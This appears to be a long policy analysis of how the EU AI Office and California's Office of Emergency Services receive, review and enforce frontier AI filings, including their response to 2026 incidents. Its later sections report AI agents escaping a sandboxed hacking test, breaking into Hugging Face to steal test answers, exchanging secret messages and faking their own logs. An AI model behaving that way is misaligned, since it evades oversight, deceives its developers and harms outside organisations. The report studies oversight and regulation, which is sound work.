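Companies must normally submit documents digitally, with a secure electronic signature that identifies the sender. A document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. A file does not count as received if it is unusable, contains malware or has a signature the Commission cannot verify. The Commission must then tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem. Companies can use registered post or hand delivery in exceptional circumstances. These rules are more careful than BIS's plan to take quarterly notifications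 at an ordinary government email address, although the Commission can decide the channel's technical specifications separately.

An outside evaluator must promise to keep sensitive information confidential and maintain "appropriate security protocols". The Commission has to assess those protocols before appointing anyone, and it can dismiss an evaluator who fails to protect business secrets. But the regulation does not define "appropriate". A university group that uses good passwords and encrypted laptops might satisfy a company worried about its competitors but still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

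Model weights would be safest left where they are. The regulation lets the Commission request access to the computers that host a model, so evaluators could work on Larkfield's own systems without bringing a copy to Brussels. Larkfield could then log the test questions and train its next model to answer them well. To prevent this, the Commission can make a company switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity.

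National authorities are another group of readers. If a national regulator cannot finish investigating a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool, because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply that information. A filing could therefore help in a case that the office knew nothing about, but its security would also depend on the national regulator's systems. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 member states.

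A company accused of breaking the rules has a right to see the evidence. After the Commission sends it preliminary findings, a limited number of its outside lawyers and outside technical experts can read the documents in the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not pass on what they read. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document when disclosure would do too much harm. These rules make a fine easier to defend in court, but a developer that sends the Commission something sensitive cannot be sure that only officials will read it.

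### The powers in force from 2 August 2026

The Commission now has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models, and each of them requires different skills.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Who it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | People who know which tests and logs ought to exist |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through outside experts | Engineers who can draw out a model's full abilities, and specialists in subjects such as biology |
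| 93 | Request compliance, safety measures, or a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | People who can judge whether a proposed fix would work |
| 101 | Impose fines | Investigators and lawyers who can turn technical findings into evidence |

Suppose that one of Larkfield's agents, running on a model Larkfield sells in the EU, has broken into another company's server. Under Article 91, the Commission could demand the agent's logs and instructions. Larkfield would risk a fine if it ignored the demand or sent incomplete or misleading answers. The official writing the request has to be precise, because asking for "all relevant safety information" could bring in thousands of pages without the one log that shows what the agent was trying to do.

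If the logs were not enough to tell whether Larkfield had met its obligations, the Commission could evaluate the model under Article 92. It could also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The access it requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but can include source code, model weights and anything else the developer's own employees can access. Evaluators would need technical skills beyond prompting a chatbot to make much use of that access.

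Article 93 would let the Commission tell Larkfield to fix the problem. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" at EU level, so a weak evaluation would undermine the later steps. Larkfield could instead offer commitments, such as running its agents on computers with no internet connection, and the Commission could make them binding. Somebody would then have to check that the isolation worked and Larkfield kept it in place.

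The July regulation lets the Commission act before it has finished an investigation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can take temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the company broke the rules. This is the closest the EU comes to an emergency power over frontier models. To use it within days, the office would need a few people who could make that finding and persuade senior officials to act on it.

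This is less certain for a model that a company uses only in-house, because the Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market. If the agent had run on an experimental model that Larkfield never released, Larkfield's lawyers could have argued that the Commission had no right to the logs.

For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of *T* euros, the maximum fine is

max(0.03 *T*, 15,000,000)

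The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, and one with €20 billion up to €600 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model. But according to the Future of Life Institute's account of Article 101, the higher maximum applies to all four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access and ignoring a requested measure.

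The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before fining it. The response may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, which offers modest protection against overlong filings that hide their main point. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a new request for documents, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. An understaffed office could therefore return to an old case, but a late fine would do nothing about the danger a model posed at the time.

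The Commission has plenty of experience with the legal side of this work. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months of the main duties taking effect. None of the early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. The team enforcing it was larger than the AI Office's and had years of competition cases to learn from. The AI Office can probably find lawyers in the rest of the Commission more easily than it can find people who know how to test a model for deception.

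The detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

### New tasks from the 2026 amendments

The EU gave the office more work just before enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. The office now also supervises many AI products built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group makes both, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

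CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI used in law enforcement, border management and courts, and reports that the amendments gave the office new investigative powers. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text that the European Parliament approved in June, which explains some of the duties of the new role. If a national authority asks the office to act against a product, the office should say within four months whether it will. The Commission also becomes responsible for checking some products before they go on sale.

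There is a good case for putting one body in charge of both a model and the products built on it, because a complaint about Larkfield's chatbot might reveal a weakness that Larkfield left out of its filing on the model. But product supervision could pull staff away from frontier risks. Members of the public can now report suspected breaches to the office, which also has to enforce rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes. Many complaints about unlabelled images would be more visible than an unread risk assessment, much as delayed export licences attract more attention at BIS than its AI survey did.

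The amendments reduce the pressure by postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission also began looking for 53 extra people to handle centralised enforcement and the sandbox. It is unclear whether the 40 or so posts expected in 2027 are among those 53. If they are, much of the apparent growth in the supervisory units will go towards the new tasks, and the number of people available to read frontier developers' filings may hardly change.

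Parliament proposed an article that would have legally required more resources for the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The text it approved in June instead says in an introductory recital that the Commission should give the office adequate people, money and equipment, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, and this one does not change the EU's normal budget process.

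## California's emergency office as a recipient, from September 2025

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires frontier developers to report to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which has much weaker powers than the EU AI Office and fewer known AI staff. Newsom's 2026–27 budget proposal included two posts for this work. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 does not require it to read their regular summaries of risks from internal model use. The law doesn't let the office demand further documents, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties.

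### How Cal OES became the recipient

Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a new approach. SB 53 drew on their recommendations. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

Late amendments to the bill removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm.

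Under the same amendments, developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from models they use in-house, but had to send Cal OES confidential summaries instead. Because the law requires neither publication nor an audit, Cal OES staff may be the only outsiders who ever see a company's account of these risks.

### Why choose a disaster agency?

Cal OES already had much of what an agency needs to spread an urgent warning. Its State Warning Center operates day and night. Cal OES also leads the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates information sharing among government agencies, utilities and universities, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. The head of Cal OES is also the Governor's Homeland Security Advisor, according to the State of California's *0690 Office of Emergency Services*, so a serious report could reach the Governor quickly. Cal OES also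 had a related duty under state law to analyse, as appropriate, how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through mass-casualty events, according to Counsel Stack's *GOV Code § 11549.65* (2026).

Suppose one of Larkfield's agents is moving through a water company's computers at three in the morning. The warning centre could wake the right people, and the cybersecurity centre could alert other water companies. Neither would need to know why the agent was doing this. A newly created AI regulator might understand the agent better but have no staff on duty until nine.

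However, SB 53 does not guarantee that Cal OES would receive the 24-hour warning about an imminent danger, which may go to a local police force instead. Cal OES is only certain to be owed the ordinary report, which may take 15 days, too late for a warning centre to add much.

Another advantage is that Cal OES, like NASA in American aviation, does not impose penalties, so companies may be more frank with it. Reporting is less separate from enforcement in California than in aviation, however, because Cal OES may pass a company's report to other state agencies.

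The main argument against Cal OES is that its expertise is in other areas. Most of its money goes to grants and disaster funding. During a major wildfire, managers would have good reason to reassign the staff who read AI risk summaries, and nobody outside the office would notice the delay.

Cal OES has also struggled to replace the state's 911 system, a project described in the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March. Cal OES originally expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. Between 2019 and March 2026 the state spent $456.6 million, and the expected completion date slipped to 2030. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but Senate staff also wrote that earlier updates from Cal OES had omitted or understated significant challenges. Another part of the agency runs the project, so it is weak evidence about how well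 the cybersecurity centre will handle AI filings. It is more relevant to how much legislators can rely on the agency's own account of its progress.

Cal OES is a reasonable choice for spreading warnings, but SB 53 mostly gives it slow technical reading, for which it may be poorly suited.

### Incident reports

Four kinds of filing are possible under SB 53, and the law requires Cal OES to review only one of them. The table is based on the text of the law as reproduced by AGORA.

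| Filing | Sender | Timing | Must Cal OES review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Yes |
| Incident report from the public | Anyone | No deadline | No, but it may |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The law doesn't say so |
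| Whistleblower report | Employees who work on these risks | No deadline | No; the Attorney General receives these |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger that could, in a single event, contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

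An emergency planner can recognise a report of deaths or injuries, but it takes an AI specialist to judge whether a model deceived its developer or made a mistake, and whether the deception made a catastrophe more likely. Reports of such deception are also the only kind likely to arrive before anyone has been harmed. Nobody was hurt in Larkfield's original case, so the company would have to report it only if the agent had deceived its engineers in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

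Cal OES would be well placed to notice if the definition excluded important events, but SB 53 does not direct it to recommend changes. The Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on three other definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

The four items required in an incident report include the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it, although the deadline runs from discovery. If Larkfield reported on 30 June an incident from 1 May, it might be on time or more than six weeks late, and it would not have to show which. Companies also do not have to name the model, say whether the incident is over or describe what they did to contain it.

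Cal OES could probably add questions to the form, because the statute lists what the reporting mechanism must include and doesn't forbid additions. It is less clear that a company would have to answer them.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the 15-day deadline was too strict because a company may not know all the facts by then. SB 53 lets companies file an amended report later but does not require them to, so Cal OES could be left with an early, mistaken account.

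Cal OES could also stop receiving some reports. It can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, even if that standard did not require it to send California a copy. This would save companies from reporting twice. The option matters little for now because frontier developers have no regular federal reporting duty.

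### Summaries of internal use

The summaries could give Cal OES its earliest warning of a dangerous model, because they cover models that a company may never release. But SB 53 leaves most of the details to the developer. It does not list what a summary must contain, and it requires a summary only of "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that does few assessments will have little to report. A developer could also write to Cal OES and specify a different schedule, such as every six months. The schedule must be "reasonable", but the law does not say who decides whether it is.

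Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers. It must also set up a way to receive the summaries and protect them, but it has no duty to review them. The Assembly Appropriations Committee made the same distinction when it estimated the bill's cost, expecting Cal OES to "receive" summaries and "review" incident reports.

If ten large developers filed every three months, Cal OES would get 40 summaries a year. Adding the 20 incident reports assumed in earlier examples makes 60 filings, and the office could legally leave the summaries, two-thirds of the total, unread. Staff may read them, and the strict rules on access suggest that legislators expected somebody to do so. But a busy manager will normally put a legal duty ahead of an optional task.

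The omission matters most when two filings conflict. Suppose Larkfield states in its July summary that its internal agents have no internet access, then reports in September that an agent deceived its engineers and reached another company's server. Either something changed over the summer or the July summary was wrong. Cal OES would notice the conflict only if someone had already read the summary or went back to it after the incident.

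### Who may see the filings

The exemption from California's public records law covers whistleblower reports as well as developers' filings. The Legislature justified it by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption stops a journalist from forcing Cal OES to release a report, but unlike the Defense Production Act, it does not generally forbid officials from disclosing one.

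The stricter need-to-know rule covers "any reports related to internal use", so besides the summaries, it may apply to an incident report if the developer has stated that the incident involved internal use. The law has no comparable access rule for other incident reports.

The same business groups warned that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries, and objected to quarterly reporting as unnecessary. The security concern is fair, although the groups had an interest in lighter rules. A thief who obtained the summaries from every large developer could learn which company had the weakest controls on its internal agents. Less frequent reporting would put fewer documents at risk, but a single detailed summary could still be useful to a spy.

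The law largely lets officials decide whether to share incident reports. CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet, reported that legislators and Governor Newsom would receive them, perhaps with redactions, but the statute permits this without requiring it.

The sharing clause covers incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention internal-use summaries. Cal OES might still be able to show a summary to a federal specialist under the need-to-know rule if lawyers accepted that the specialist counted as "personnel", but a cautious lawyer could advise against it. That would be a serious problem because Cal OES has few AI experts of its own and would need outside help most with these summaries.

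### From Cal OES to the Attorney General

SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand Larkfield's logs, inspect the company or test its models. Other state laws may give officials general powers to investigate, but SB 53 does not connect any such powers to filings made under it.

Larkfield would not face a penalty under SB 53 just for refusing to hand over the logs. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for four things: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own published safety framework. These rules still give Cal OES some indirect influence. Larkfield risks a lawsuit if it gives a misleading answer about catastrophic risk. And if Larkfield promised in its framework to cooperate with authorities after an incident, a refusal might break that promise.

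Cal OES can send a suspicious incident report to the Attorney General, whose department should be among the state agencies allowed to receive it. The law does not require a referral, even if the report is plainly late, and sets no criteria or deadline for one. It is less certain that Cal OES could also share the July summary that contradicted Larkfield's incident report, because the sharing clause omits summaries. The Attorney General could seek the summary through the courts, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong with it.

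The Attorney General can also learn of a problem from a company's employees. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a breach of the law. They can do so before an incident happens. SB 53 does not name Cal OES as a recipient, although California's general whistleblower law remains in force. The Attorney General could therefore have an engineer's warning while Cal OES has the company's reassuring summary. SB 53 lets the two agencies share the engineer's report but does not require them to compare it with the summary.

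A successful lawsuit could cost a company up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. A large developer might worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the money.

SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that has trained a frontier model must report a critical safety incident, but the law provides no civil penalty if it doesn't. The business groups had complained that the bill focused too much on developers' size, since small companies can also build powerful models.

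### The reporting portal

Developers and members of the public file through an online portal, which accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries. The portal is linked from the Cal OES cybersecurity centre's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which describes the portal as secure and the filings as confidential.

Cal OES does not explain on the submission page who opens a filing, how quickly, or how staff decide which filings are urgent. It also doesn't say there where the documents are stored or whether contractors can read them.

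Some of this secrecy is sensible, because details of the storage system could help an attacker. A general description of how the office triages reports would reveal much less. Cal OES could say, for example, that an AI specialist sees every incident report from a developer within two working days. Companies would then know when to expect a call, and legislators could ask whether the agency was meeting its target.

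Accepting reports from the public makes triage more important. A researcher outside the company may notice a dangerous incident first, but people may also use the portal to complain about rude chatbots. Cal OES has no duty to review public reports, so it can set the complaints aside, but someone has to sort the reports first to avoid discarding the researcher's as well.

### Two posts for the work

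Cal OES requested two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53, starting in 2026–27. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's agenda, these would establish the two reporting mechanisms, one for incidents and one for summaries. The description does not mention technical analysis. For comparison, the same page lists three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations.

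The request was smaller than legislators might have expected. In 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that Cal OES's continuing costs could be "in the low millions of dollars annually", depending on staffing, with possible extra costs for setting up computer systems. Senate staff later noted that the request did not match the estimates made while the bill was under discussion. The administration said late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of that analysis, though it may have meant a different analysis from the Assembly's.

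The Attorney General's Department of Justice fared better. The 2025 analysis estimated that enforcement would cost the department at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired staff. The department requested eight positions and $2.2 million for the first year.

| Agency | 2025 cost estimate | Posts requested for 2026–27 | Money requested for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Possibly low millions of dollars a year | 2 | $618,000 |
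| Department of Justice | At least low hundreds of thousands of dollars, if it hired enforcement staff | 8 | $2.2 million |

Senate staff recommended both requests without changes, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's voting list for 28 May. The subcommittee approved each by two votes to one, according to the committee's record of the meeting, and approved the pet evacuation posts unanimously.

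Even if the final budget kept the money for the posts, it would not have been available until California's budget year began on 1 July, six months after developers' duties took effect. Cal OES would have had to handle the earliest filings with existing staff or other funds.

Two people might be enough to read the filings. On the earlier assumptions, five filings a month would take 150 of their 240 hours, leaving 90 to run the portal, answer companies' questions and write the annual report. But a single incident needing 300 hours of work would occupy both for more than five weeks. They also could not keep a specialist on duty around the clock, which would take about six people because a month has about 730 hours.

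These calculations assume that both employees can interpret a frontier AI filing, but the budget papers do not show that they can. A project manager and a software developer could set up the two reporting mechanisms without being able to judge a risk assessment. The funding averages $309,000 per post, so some of it may be for software or outside help.

Cal OES had 1,914 posts in the budget proposal, but that total includes people who manage grants, radio networks and disaster recovery, and it doesn't show how many staff understand AI. The cybersecurity centre is the most likely source of help within the agency. Under another law, AB 979, it was due to get two more posts to write a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity. The steps announced by August also included an expanded role for the centre as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence (Governor of California, 2026). As at the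 EU AI Office, though, cybersecurity experience would be less useful for judging biological risks or a model's deception.

Cal OES appears to have hired at least one specialist. Michael Chen, who worked at Oxford on the November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is now at Cal OES, according to the report's author list. The report is a long study of how to implement SB 53, so Chen should understand the law and the choices behind it. The list doesn't give a job title, so it is unclear whether Chen is reading filings, designing the system or doing something else.

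The Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts before recommending stronger AI rules in November 2026, according to the Governor of California. It is unclear from the announcement whether Cal OES staff used those discussions to share what they had learned from the filings.

### What Cal OES has not disclosed

Cal OES has not published how many incident reports or summaries it has received or reviewed, how long a review takes, or whether it has referred anything to the Attorney General, so outsiders cannot tell whether its budget for two people fits the workload.

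The first official account is due on 1 January 2027, in a report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor every year. The report's entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing yet in a copy from August 2026.

The report does not have to mention the summaries or the backlog of incident reports. Because there are so few developers, even a brief description might identify the company if Cal OES reviewed only one incident in 2026. Officials could therefore reasonably leave out the details that would show whether they had understood the incident.

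Legislators could ask Cal OES to report more without breaching any company's confidence. The office could report how many filings of each kind it had received and read, the average time to a first review, and how many reviewers had technical training. It could also report how often companies refused to answer follow-up questions, which would help legislators decide whether the office needs the power to compel answers.

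Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* includes, among the reports for 2025, an account of the cybersecurity centre's spending and activities in 2023–24. On the same timetable, an account of 2026–27, the first budget year with posts for SB 53, would not appear until 2028.

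## What the agencies did with the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The incidents were the first serious test of the agencies that receive AI filings. OpenAI told the EU AI Office about the best-known case, and the office later demanded more information from leading developers. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) concluded that the same case was not reportable. By early December there was no public sign that the AI Office had tested a model, ordered a change or fined anyone over the incidents.

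### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The AI agents being tested escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

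On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

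| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI notices irregular activity |
| June to July | Agents escape an internal test and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| By 21 July, according to Commission officials | OpenAI privately informs the European Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which had disclosed three intrusions the day before |
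| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to fine developers and evaluate their models |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official tells a legislative hearing that the hack was not reportable |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the hack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) quotes a Commission official who said that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, also says that OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office.

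The evidence favours the Commission's account. Its officials had a reason to appear well informed, but in September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a different incident. If the Commission were only protecting its image, it would have had little reason to volunteer that.

Benifei may still have had a point. The official did not say how much warning the Commission had received. A phone call on the morning of 21 July, for example, would have come before OpenAI's blog post but five days after Hugging Face's announcement, too late to warn other possible victims. A confidential notice to the AI Office also might not have reached members of Parliament, so Benifei may have learned of the hack from the blog.

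OpenAI gave its notice at least 12 days before the Commission could have fined it for staying silent. The duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, so the notice is some evidence that a legal duty can work before penalties are available. The evidence is weak because Hugging Face had already revealed the attack and OpenAI was about to identify itself as the source.

### Incidents the AI Office learned of from others

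OpenAI did not report two other known incidents to the AI Office. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. The other involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

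A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Earlier that month, the Commission had publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously.

The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how severe an incident must be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face hack seems to be the worst of its known incidents. That is plausible, but the facts of the RubyGems case are disputed, and if the agents only retrieved public information, there may have been nothing serious to report.

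The AI Office can settle such a dispute by demanding the agents' logs, but only if it hears about the incident. In the RubyGems case, it relied on outside researchers, who discovered the May incident in September. The number of reports the office receives is therefore a poor guide to how many incidents have occurred.

### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office titled its first formal letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The letters followed two tracks, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen.

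| | Safety | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models; Virkkunen did not name or count them | More than 30 companies |
| How the Commission chose them | It left out some developers with which it had already been in close dialogue | They had not published the required form on training data or had not answered informal questions |
| Questions | How they stop people or AI from stealing a model; what access they give outside evaluators and how they use safety advice; how they monitor a released model | How they comply with EU copyright rules |

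The copyright list required little technical knowledge, because anyone can check whether a company has published a form or answered an email. Writing the safety questions took more expertise. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the office was well prepared and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

A company that ignored the first letter would not have faced an immediate fine. The Commission could send a second request and fine the company if it still did not answer. This gives companies a fair chance to correct a mistake but also lets an uncooperative one delay.

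In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that, according to Euronews, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and the AI Office had sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones, but they were probably the August ones, because Virkkunen said in October that they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, as the August requests had.

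The Commission has not published its reasons for finding the documents insufficient. Someone must have read the documents, but not necessarily understood them well. An analyst might have noticed that a company's explanation of the escape did not match its logs, or only that an answer was missing.

### The follow-up questions

On 9 October the EU's scientific panel of outside experts held a special meeting on the incidents. The panel also discussed how well people can monitor advanced models and the prospect of AI improving itself, according to the European Commission. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

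By 24 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject about six weeks earlier, so its advice may have shaped the question.

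These questions were specific enough to suggest that the office was following the companies' answers and the technical debate. They also suggest that it still lacked some basic facts, since the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been four months after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI had disclosed further cases in September, so the office may have been updating an earlier count.

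Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal of models from the market. The signatories evidently thought the Commission had not taken these steps. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, but in November it still described its work as gathering information from the companies.

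It made sense for the Commission to ask questions first, because it needs to know which model and safeguards to evaluate. The delay would be harder to defend if the same weakness could cause another escape while the Commission waited for answers. In September the Commission said it was discussing planned changes to control techniques with OpenAI and other developers. Those talks may have reduced the danger without a formal order, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies changed anything because the Commission asked.

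### Enough staff to read the answers

The AI Office probably had enough people to read the answers but too few to also test the models. According to figures that Pisonero Hernández reported, at least 21 of the 71 staff in its two supervisory units had technical backgrounds.

Suppose that 30 companies sent copyright answers that each took 30 hours to review. The 30 or so people in the compliance unit, working 120 hours a month each, could finish those 900 hours of work in about a week. If five developers also sent safety answers that took 300 hours each, the 21 technical staff could review them in less than three weeks. Five is only a guess, based on the number of leading developers Euractiv contacted for comment.

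Evaluations would take much longer. At the earlier estimate of 2,400 hours per model, testing one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic would occupy all 21 people for almost two months. If the companies had answered by late September, the office would have had to put aside most of its other technical work to finish both evaluations by early December.

The staff shortage could therefore explain why the office had announced no evaluations, but not a failure to read the answers. The expansion that the Commission was promoting on 31 July (Fortune, 2026) would probably come too late to help with the first round of answers.

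### Whether the AI Act covers an internal test

Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required anyone to report the Hugging Face hack. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Constantin also cites lawyers who think the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

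The main counterargument is that one of the two models was already a product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) also consider the hack reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the EU's scientific panel, although the panel does not decide what the law means.

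The argument for coverage is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model, because an internal test of a model already on sale is not a pre-market test of that model. OpenAI could reply that the exemption should apply to the whole experiment because it also involved an unreleased model. The exemption would be a much better defence if an escape involved only an unreleased model.

This uncertainty affects some of the Commission's questions more than others. Its authority is fairly clear when it asks how a developer protects and monitors models that are on the European market. A company could more easily object to a demand for the logs of a particular internal test. OpenAI voluntarily supplied documents about its incident, so the Commission could learn something without having to prove that it could demand them. It would need a firmer legal basis to fine a company that refused.

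### Why California received no report

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a scale or type that the hack did not cause. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, and Arnold and Llerena examined each of its conditions in July.

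| Condition | Why the hack might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available method; it was not yet public whether they had hidden what they did |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not attacks on a real company | The hack did begin during a test of hacking ability |
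| The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Agents that can hack on their own could do more damage | So could most more capable models; nobody was hurt and financial losses were limited |

All three conditions must hold at once. Arnold and Llerena thought the last was the hardest to meet.

Stronger evidence of deception appeared in late August, after Snow spoke, when the AI research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the hack. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer than taking a shortcut in a test does.

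Cal OES may still have been right, because the hack might not meet the condition about catastrophic risk. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but it does not explain how the office judged the faked logs or whether it looked at the case again after the investigation.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the reporting requirement is circular. An agency often needs more information to tell whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to report that information only if the model did. The developer makes the first judgement and has an obvious interest in a narrow interpretation.

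Cal OES could have checked any confidential summaries of internal-use risk that OpenAI had already filed. They might have described the test environment or considered whether agents could escape it. The office has not said publicly whether it had any such summaries or reviewed them after the hack.

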